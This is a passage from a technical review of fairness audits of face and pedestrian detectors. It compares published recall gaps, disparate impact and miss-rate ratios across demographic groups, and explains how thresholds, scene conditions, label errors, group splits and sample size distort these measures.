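Part of the recall gap between women and men may come from the annotation. The team found that two of the better detectors had located most of the faces they were counted as having missed. The annotators had drawn loose boxes and the detectors tight ones, so the overlap fell below the threshold. This happened with small faces in a picture of men, which lowered the men's recall.

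Moussi and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector on WIDER-FAIR, their set of 16,256 images in which one annotator recorded each person's perceived sex and ethnicity. It found 76.0% of women's faces and 73.0% of men's, averaged over IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.65. In the ethnicity experiments, detection was worst for Black people's faces, but recall was above 83% for all four groups, well above the figures for either sex. The two sets of results must therefore come from different models or different test faces, so the gap by sex shouldn't be compared with the gap by ethnicity.

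An earlier study of the same source photographs, a 2022 study by Yang, Gupta and others at Amazon, paid annotators to label more than 35,000 faces by sex, age and skin tone instead of ethnicity. Moussi and colleagues report that it also found darker-skinned people at a disadvantage. They object that the Amazon team used software to decide when it had enough faces of a given group, since the software's own bias could affect which faces ended up in the set. They also mention a 2021 study in which face detectors did worse on women, so the direction of the gap between the sexes is not settled.

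Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, measured how much a detector's output changes when a photograph is degraded, rather than recall. They applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and snow, at five strengths to about 66,000 photographs. They ran over 5 million images through three commercial services, from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and three academic detectors. The output changed more for people who were older, masculine-looking, darker-skinned or dimly lit. The gaps between groups were generally no smaller in the commercial services than in the academic detectors.

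The team's photographs had no annotated face boxes to use as ground truth, so they compared each system's output on the damaged photograph with its output on the original. A system that missed a darker-skinned man in both versions would count as perfectly stable. The results therefore don't measure recall, and an auditor can't derive a TPR gap or a DI from them.

### The published rates on one scale

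The table restates the published group rates. The rates from Li and colleagues are averages over eight detectors. Unless otherwise noted in the table, a person or face counts as found at an IoU of 0.5.

| Study and detector | Better-served group | Worse-served group | TPR gap (points) | DI | Miss-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, eight detectors | Adults, 76.3% | Children, 56.1% | 20.1 | 0.74 | 1.8 |
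| Li and colleagues, eight detectors | Men, 79.7% | Women, 78.5% | 1.2 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| Li and colleagues, eight detectors | Darker skin, 70.3% | Lighter skin, 69.9% | 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Gustafson and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | Tone 1, 98.4% | Tone 10, 96.5% | 1.9 | 0.98 | 2.2 |
| The same, IoU 0.75 | Tone 1, 85.0% | Tone 10, 80.4% | 4.6 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Gustafson and colleagues, DETR | Tone 1, 99.0% | Tone 10, 98.2% | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.8 |
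| Gustafson and colleagues, Detic | Older, 76.4% | Younger, 74.1% | 2.3 | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| Gustafson and colleagues, OFA | Younger, 28.5% | Older, 26.2% | 2.3 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Mittal and colleagues, MTCNN | Women, 85.5% | Men, 72.8% | 12.7 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| Mittal and colleagues, BlazeFace | Women, 70.9% | Men, 62.1% | 8.8 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Mittal and colleagues, DSFD | Women, 99.1% | Men, 93.5% | 5.7 | 0.94 | 7.6 |
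| Mittal and colleagues, RetinaFace | Women, 90.6% | Men, 85.8% | 4.8 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Moussi and colleagues, YOLOv5, IoU 0.5 to 0.65 | Women, 76.0% | Men, 73.0% | 3.0 | 0.96 | 1.1 |

Only the DI for children is below 0.8. Detic and OFA have the same gap, but OFA's DI is lower because it finds so few people of any age. DSFD's miss-rate ratio of 7.6 is far above the others, but it depends on a single missed face. The percentages imply that DSFD missed 1 of 117 women and 11 of 169 men, so missing one more woman would have lowered the ratio to 3.8.

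Li and colleagues came closest to reporting both measures. They define the difference in selection rates as well as the difference in true-positive rates, observe that the two are identical for pedestrian detection, and print only one. They also cite the four-fifths rule as a reason to study fairness between groups, but they don't calculate a ratio. A ratio would have told readers something new, because the gap and DI rank some of their eight detectors differently. These are the results for three of them:

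| Detector | Adults found | Children found | TPR gap (points) | DI | Miss-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRNet | 55.3% | 38.8% | 16.6 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.8% | 73.9% | 20.8 | 0.78 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 87.4% | 57.5% | 29.8 | 0.66 | 3.4 |

PRNet's recall is more even than Faster R-CNN's when measured by the recall gap, but less even when measured by disparate impact. Across all eight detectors, the two measures disagree on six of the 28 pairs. By miss-rate ratio, Faster R-CNN looks by far the worst of these three, although it finds nearly twice as many children as PRNet.

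### What rebalanced training changed

Wilson's team also tried to shrink the gap by changing the loss, the total of the detector's errors on the training images. A detector learns by reducing this total. BDD100K's training images contain about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned pedestrians, so errors on lighter-skinned people have more influence on what the detector learns. The team gave errors on darker-skinned people two, three, five or ten times their normal weight in the part of the loss that covers labelling and adjusting the boxes.

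With triple weight, average precision at an IoU of 0.75 rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap shrank from 6.3 to 5.1 points, a change smaller than the variation between training runs, so the evidence that both groups gained is stronger than the evidence that the gap narrowed. The method did not level down, that is, equalize the groups by making detection worse for lighter-skinned people. A tenfold weight worked slightly less well than a triple one at this IoU.

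Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned the MTCNN detector on their own photographs, first on all of them and then on a selection with equal numbers of women and men. Moussi and colleagues instead left one group at a time out of the training images, while keeping the number of images the same. The table shows how recall changed, measured at an IoU threshold of 0.6 for MTCNN and averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.65 for YOLOv5.

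| Detector and training images | Better-served group | Worse-served group | TPR gap (points) | DI | Miss-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN, original | Women, 70.9% | Men, 56.2% | 14.7 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| MTCNN, further training on all photographs | Women, 94.9% | Men, 77.5% | 17.4 | 0.82 | 4.4 |
| MTCNN, further training on a gender-balanced set | Women, 94.9% | Men, 78.1% | 16.8 | 0.82 | 4.3 |
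| YOLOv5, both sexes | Women, 76.0% | Men, 73.0% | 3.0 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| YOLOv5, no women | Women, 74.5% | Men, 73.1% | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| YOLOv5, no men | Women, 78.8% | Men, 71.1% | 7.7 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| YOLOv5, no Indian faces | Indian, 92.0% | Black, 86.5% | 5.5 | 0.94 | 1.7 |
| YOLOv5, no Black faces | Indian, 92.0% | Black, 83.5% | 8.5 | 0.91 | 2.1 |

The two measures disagree about whether the further training made MTCNN fairer. The recall gap widened from 14.7 to 17.4 points, but DI rose from 0.79 to 0.82, enough to cross the four-fifths threshold. Recall improved for both sexes, by 23.9 points for women and 21.3 for men, so the gap grew. But men's recall started lower and rose by a larger proportion, so DI improved. The ratio of men's miss rate to women's nearly tripled, because the detector now missed only 6 of the 117 women.

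Balancing the photographs by gender made almost no difference compared with training on all of them, equivalent to finding one more of the 169 men. Balancing by skin tone may have helped more. The standard deviation across skin tones was 8.44 points for the original detector, 6.54 after training on all the photographs and 5.60 after training on a set balanced by skin tone. Mittal and colleagues don't give the recall for each tone after this training, so readers can't tell which groups gained.

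For YOLOv5, leaving out women's faces halved the recall gap between men and women, but only because the detector became worse at finding women. Men's recall hardly changed, so this is a case of levelling down.

Leaving Asian or Indian faces out of the training images did not lower recall for the omitted group, but leaving out Black faces did. Recall for Black faces was 83.5% with no Black faces in the training images, compared with 85.7% with no Asian faces and 86.5% with no Indian faces. Black faces had the lowest recall in every version of the detector, including those trained on Black faces.

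## How thresholds, scene conditions, group labels and sample size change the measures

An auditor can change a detector's recall gap and disparate impact ratio (DI) without retraining the detector, by choosing a different confidence threshold, a different rule for how well a box must fit, a different set of photographs or a different way of sorting people into groups. These changes sometimes move the two measures in opposite directions. Both measures can also shift by chance when a group is small.

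### The confidence threshold

Suppose a detector finds 60% of one group and 50% of another, and lowering the confidence threshold raises these rates to 90% and 85%. The gap halves from 10 points to 5, and DI rises from 0.83 to 0.94, although the network has not changed. The detector also draws more boxes around bins and lamp posts, which neither measure counts. The miss-rate ratio, however, rises from 1.25 to 1.5, which means a larger disparity, as Scanlan's argument predicts.

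Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran their eight pedestrian detectors at four thresholds. They give the overall miss rate, the gap between postures and the share of people in each posture, and the recall for each posture follows from these. This is the result for YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector:

| Confidence threshold | Bent or parted legs | Legs together | Gap (points) | DI | Miss-rate ratio |
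|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.6% | 73.2% | 11.4 | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 74.1% | 60.3% | 13.8 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 42.9% | 30.3% | 12.6 | 0.71 | 1.2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 makes the detector appear fairer by the recall gap but less fair by disparate impact. The gap shrinks because recall falls sharply for every group. It is 0 when the threshold is so low that the detector finds everyone and when it is so high that the detector finds no one, so it is largest somewhere in between.

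The threshold can also affect which of two detectors looks fairer. At a threshold of 0.25, the posture gap was 2.9 points for the detector F2DNet and 10.5 for the detector MGAN, but at 0.75 it was 10.8 for both. Between those thresholds, F2DNet's overall miss rate rose from 11% to 40%, while MGAN's rose only from 42% to 47%. The same score evidently means different things in the two networks, so using the same threshold for both doesn't make the comparison fair. A better comparison would set each detector's threshold so that both draw the same number of false boxes per image.

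An auditor should fix the threshold before comparing the groups, because otherwise it is easy to find one that makes the detector look good. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a test of software that spots deepfake videos, does this by setting one threshold on genuine videos and applying it to the fakes from every group. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a study of face recognition, recalculates its measures across a range of thresholds to see whether the conclusions hold.

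Gustafson and colleagues measured the small gaps on FACET at the most lenient setting possible, counting every predicted box whatever its confidence. For the larger YOLOv12 model, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found a posture gap of 4.6 points when they kept every box and 12.1 points at a confidence threshold of 0.25. Skin-tone gaps may behave differently, but a car discards low-confidence boxes, and FACET's figures don't cover that case.

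### How tightly a box has to fit

FACET's results by hair type show how much the IoU threshold can matter. Each gap here is the Faster R-CNN's recall for lighter-skinned people minus its recall for darker-skinned people, so a negative figure means that it found darker-skinned people more often:

| Hair type | Gap at IoU 0.5 | Gap at IoU 0.75 | DI at IoU 0.75 | Gap averaged over ten IoU levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
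| Dreadlocks | −0.2 | 9.1 | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| Bald | 2.3 | 10.3 | 0.88 | 6.6 |
| Coily | −0.3 | 6.4 | 0.93 | 3.3 |
| Straight | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.99 | −0.5 |

For people with dreadlocks, DI is almost exactly 1 at an IoU of 0.5 and 0.90 at 0.75. Gustafson and colleagues describe this as a 50-fold increase in the disparity, but the gap at 0.5 was only 0.2 points, so nearly any gap would be a large multiple of it. The 0.2-point gap also favoured darker-skinned people.

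The nine-point gap at an IoU of 0.75 needs care because the last column shows an average gap of 2.4 points over ten IoU levels. The eight levels other than 0.5 and 0.75 must therefore average about 1.9 points, so 0.75 is an unusually bad level for this group. For bald people, the same calculation gives 6.7 points for the other eight levels, so that gap doesn't depend on which level the auditor picks.

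Annotators' habits also affect the result at strict IoU thresholds. Many of Gustafson's annotators at first drew boxes that included objects the person was holding, such as a guitar, and the team had to correct them. Annotators could qualify with an IoU of 0.85 against the reference boxes, so two annotators' boxes for the same person could easily have an IoU below 0.9. The usual average still includes thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95. Girrbach and colleagues found that YOLO11's recall dropped sharply at 0.9. In one of their examples, the detector's box covers the whole person and the annotator's covers only the torso and head. If annotators leave out hair, skirts or legs more often for one group, this creates a recall gap at strict thresholds.

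Recall at an IoU threshold of 0.5 is closer to measuring whether the detector found a person. A stricter threshold matters if the car uses the box to judge where the person is standing.

### Light, fog and the other people in the picture

Pathiraja and colleagues tested the detector DETR on FACET and got opposite results depending on which photographs they used. On the whole collection, it did best on the lightest skin tone and worst on the darkest. The same was true when they darkened the photographs by scaling down the pixel values. FACET has few people with very dark skin, so they repeated the test on 1,000 randomly chosen images per tone, and recall was still higher for lighter skin. But when they then removed every photograph that showed people with different tone labels, recall and precision were higher for darker skin.

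Pathiraja and colleagues suspect that DETR shares out its boxes and confidence unevenly when people of different skin tones appear together. A simpler possibility is that the filter changed which people were left. Suppose mixed photographs are more crowded, and so harder for everyone:

| | Lighter-skinned people | Found | Darker-skinned people | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with one skin tone | 900 | 92% | 500 | 94% |
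| Mixed photographs | 100 | 82% | 500 | 80% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 91% | 1,000 | 87% |

Across all photographs, the detector does worse on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people, mostly because more of the darker-skinned people are in the crowded pictures. After filtering, it does better on darker-skinned people. An auditor who reported only the gap between the highest and lowest recall would write that it had fallen from 4 points to 2, and that DI had risen from 0.96 to 0.98, without showing that the disadvantaged group had changed.

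Pathiraja and colleagues needed the filter to measure precision by group, but not to measure recall. Pedestrians with different skin tones appear together on real streets, so unfiltered recall better reflects which pedestrians a detector misses.

Unexpectedly, DETR did about equally well on all skin tones when annotators had marked people as dimly lit, but did better on lighter skin in good light. Darkening a photograph with software imitates night poorly because it adds no headlights or glare and little of the noise a camera produces in the dark.

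In the CARLA simulator, where the team could vary one factor at a time, DETR detected child-sized figures less well than adults, while sex and skin tone made little difference. The skin-tone test was weak, though, because nearly all of CARLA's pedestrians are fully clothed and show skin only on their faces and hands. The team also had just one figure for each skin-tone category, and even a thousand images of one figure provide little evidence about how well DETR detects other people with the same skin tone.

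Fog appeared to make the detector fairer. The table shows the largest differences in average recall, in percentage points:

| Fog | Body size | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 2.3 |

Pathiraja and colleagues conclude that the disparity generally shrinks as fog thickens. But a gap can also shrink because fog lowers recall for every group. In the densest fog, the gap for body size is 52% of its clear-weather value. If the highest group recall fell to less than 52% of its own clear-weather value, DI got worse even though the gap shrank. Their table reports the differences but not the recalls, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

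They also found that the difference by body size disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. But they measured the detector's average confidence in the people it correctly found, which leaves out anyone it missed. The finding therefore doesn't show that the detector spots nearby children as often as nearby adults.

### When a control explains a gap and when it hides one

An auditor who finds a gap between groups will want to know whether something other than group membership causes it, such as the height of people's bounding boxes. The usual method is to compare only people who are alike in that respect.

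Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis with only people taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. The gap between people with their legs together and those with bent or parted legs barely changed, from 6.8 points to 6.7. The gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 6.3 points to 7.7. Small people in the images therefore don't explain either gap, and including them made the orientation gap look smaller.

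The same control could be misleading when the groups are children and adults. Suppose a detector finds 60% of people with small boxes and 95% of people with large ones, regardless of age. If 80% of the children and 40% of the adults have small boxes, it finds 67% of children and 81% of adults, which is a gap of 14 points and a DI of 0.83. The disparity disappears when the auditor compares boxes of the same height. That shows the gap comes from box size, but the detector still misses 33% of children and only 19% of adults.

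Comparing children and adults at the same distance from the car would be more useful, because distance determines how long the car has to brake. A child 20 metres away has a shorter box than an adult at that distance, so the gap would remain, as it should.

Controls for visibility need similar care. Averaged over the eight detectors, a hidden ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21 points, a hidden wrist, elbow or shoulder by 12, and a hidden eye, ear or nose by 5. A parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide all of a child except the head, but an auditor who compares only people whose legs are hidden would count the adult and the child as equally visible.

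The most drastic control is to drop the difficult images. Moussi and colleagues removed every image containing a face with extreme blur or occlusion, or a face that filled less than 0.15% of the picture. They also removed images in which the annotator couldn't determine someone's sex or ethnicity, and they kept the remaining difficulty the same for every group in the test set. About half of the original 32,203 images remained. This makes it less likely that blurry photographs of one group caused the gaps they measured. But if poor lighting makes dark-skinned faces hard for both the annotator and the detector, the filter discards the faces that the detector misses, and the gap in ordinary use would be larger than the one they measured. They acknowledge that their cut-offs are arbitrary.

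### Who belongs to which group

Annotators often disagree about skin tone, partly because of lighting. Matias and colleagues point out that a person with the darkest tone on the Monk scale (10) can look like a 3 under intense light.

Random mistakes in group labels make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a detector finds 95% of one group and 85% of another group of the same size, and annotators mislabel 15% of each group as the other. The measured recalls are 93.5% and 86.5%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 7 and DI rises from 0.89 to 0.93. When the groups are the same size and have the same share of mislabelled people, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by one minus twice that share.

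Group-label errors that depend on how hard people are to see can create a recall gap where none exists. Suppose each of two groups has 80 people in the sun, of whom the detector finds 76, and 20 in the shade, of whom it finds 10. Recall is 86% for both groups. If annotators label the 20 shaded people from the lighter-skinned group as darker-skinned because they look darker in the picture, measured recall becomes 76/80, or 95%, for the lighter group and 96/120, or 80%, for the darker one. The mislabeling alone produces a 15-point gap and a DI of 0.84.

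*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) uses simulations to examine miss rates calculated with uncertain group labels. Larger samples reduced the random error but not the bias. The bias grew with what the paper calls conditional dependence, roughly how closely the labelling errors are tied to the outcome. In most scenarios, the bias was still smaller than the random error, especially for small groups.

An alternative is to measure skin colour from the pixels. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang calculate how light the skin in a photograph is and whether its hue is closer to red or yellow. They found that face-verification and image-cropping software behaved differently by hue as well as by lightness. A light-to-dark scale can't reveal the differences by hue. Their method removes the annotator's judgement, but it still measures skin as it looks under the photograph's lighting. Moussi and colleagues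 labelled ethnicity instead, partly because Barack Obama's skin tone varies between photographs in their collection.

The number of groups also affects the measured gap. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, sorted the same medical images into three skin-tone groups and then into six. They tested classifiers that judge whether a lesion is malignant, not object detectors. The gap in true-positive rates was larger with six groups for every combination of four networks and two data sets, averaging 28.6 points compared with 20.9 for three groups.

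Some of that growth follows from arithmetic alone. When an auditor splits a group in two, the group's recall is the weighted average of the two parts' recalls, so one part's recall is at least as high and the other's is at least as low. Splitting therefore cannot shrink the highest-minus-lowest gap or raise DI. Suppose a detector finds 90% of lighter-skinned people and 84% of darker-skinned people, and the darker-skinned group consists of equal halves with recalls of 88% and 80%. With two groups, the gap is 6 points and DI is 0.93. With three groups, the gap is 10 points and DI is 0.89. The finer split is more informative here because it shows which people the detector misses most often.

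But finer groups are also smaller, and Paxton and colleagues suggest that a few mistakes in small groups may account for some of their largest increases. In an extreme case, *FairTalking-Bench* divides people by gender, race and age into 48 groups, and across them two of its deepfake detectors have a disparity of 100%, the largest possible. Its 290 faked identities average only about six per group, so a single person can change a group's detection rate by around 17 points.

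### Gaps that come from chance

Chance alone can produce a large gap in measured recall between groups. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 0.9 on each of ten groups of 100 people. The standard error of each measured recall, meaning its typical distance from the true value, is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 0.03. The highest of the ten measured recalls is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value and the lowest about 1.5 below, so the expected gap is about 0.09. DI would be around 0.90, and the detector would seem to miss people in the worst group more than twice as often as people in the best.

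The expected gap depends on the number of groups and their size. For a true recall of 0.9 in every group, it is approximately:

| Groups | 100 people each | 1,000 people each | 10,000 people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.009 |

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups. Every summary measure in the paper, including the highest-to-lowest ratio, exaggerated the disparity more as the number of groups grew. An auditor who compares a gap across ten skin tones with a gap between two sexes would therefore tend to find more bias by skin tone, even if there were no bias by skin tone or sex.

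It proposes measuring the variance of recall between groups and subtracting the part due to chance, which is the average over the groups of recall × (1 − recall)/number of people. In the example of ten groups, the measured variance would average 0.0009, all of it due to chance, so the corrected figure would be about 0.

The bootstrap, a common way to express uncertainty, can fail badly here. The analyst repeatedly draws new samples from the test data, picking people at random with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies. But the original sample already contains chance differences between groups, and each redrawn sample adds more. In simulations of 100 groups with equal true performance, the bootstrap's 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. After a second correction for the redrawing, they contained it more than 99%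 of the time.

On American census data, the uncorrected method showed a clear disparity in true-positive rates by race and by age, while the corrected intervals included zero. But the corrected variance is harder to interpret than a gap between groups, and it doesn't show which group is worst off.

### Intervals for the gap and the ratio

For two groups chosen in advance, the standard formulas are simple. If the recalls are H and L, and the groups have n and m people, the approximate 95% intervals are:

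gap: (H − L) ± 1.96 × √(H(1 − H)/n + L(1 − L)/m)

log ratio: ln(L/H) ± 1.96 × √((1 − H)/(nH) + (1 − L)/(mL))

The analyst then converts the ends of the second interval back into ratios with the exponential function. Using the logarithm helps because the error in a ratio is lopsided, and it keeps negative ratios out of the interval.

FACET's percentages for people with dreadlocks are consistent with groups of 96 lighter-skinned and 105 darker-skinned people. With groups of that size, the detector would have missed 5 lighter-skinned and 15 darker-skinned people at an IoU of 0.75. The gap in miss rates is 9.1 points (interval 1.0 to 17.1), DI is 0.90 (0.83 to 0.99), and the miss-rate ratio is 2.7 (1.04 to 7.3). All three intervals barely exclude equality. Gustafson and colleagues singled out this comparison because the difference was striking, so chance is a more likely explanation than one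 would infer from the intervals alone.

The comparison of the lightest and darkest skin tones includes about 5,000 and 1,000 people, so the 1.9-point gap at an IoU of 0.5 has a much narrower interval, roughly 0.7 to 3.1 points.

The formulas understate uncertainty if the auditor first looks at ten groups and then compares the best with the worst. The auditor can instead shuffle the group labels at random many times and count how often a gap at least as large as the real one appears. The formulas also fail when a detector finds everybody in a group, because they then assign zero uncertainty to that group's recall.

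They also assume that observations are independent, so 50 frames of the same pedestrian in a test video should count as one pedestrian, not 50. *FairTalking-Bench* has eight fake videos of each person, so it shuffles whole identities instead of single videos. An auditor of a car's camera can likewise shuffle by pedestrian or street scene.

An auditor needs about 2,100 people in each group to measure a gap between recalls of 0.90 and 0.85 to within 2 percentage points either way.

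### What others need to reproduce the figures

A published gap or DI is of little use to another researcher without the choices behind it. An audit should state:

- the exact detector and its settings, including the confidence threshold, how the auditor chose it, and any limit on boxes per image (Gustafson and colleagues kept Detic's top 100);
- the IoU threshold and the rule for matching boxes to people;
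- which images and people the auditor left out, for example because they were too small, hidden or hard to label;
- who labelled the groups, on what scale, how often they agreed, and what happened to people with several labels or none;
- the number of annotated people and the number found in every group;
- the number of false boxes per image;
- which group is in the numerator of the ratio, and whether the auditor averaged over training runs before or after calculating it.

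The counts for each group are the most valuable item, because they also let others calculate the intervals or merge groups to match another study. Percentages rounded to a whole number don't allow this. If a detector finds "99%" of one group and "98%" of another, the ratio of their miss rates could be anywhere from 1 to 5.
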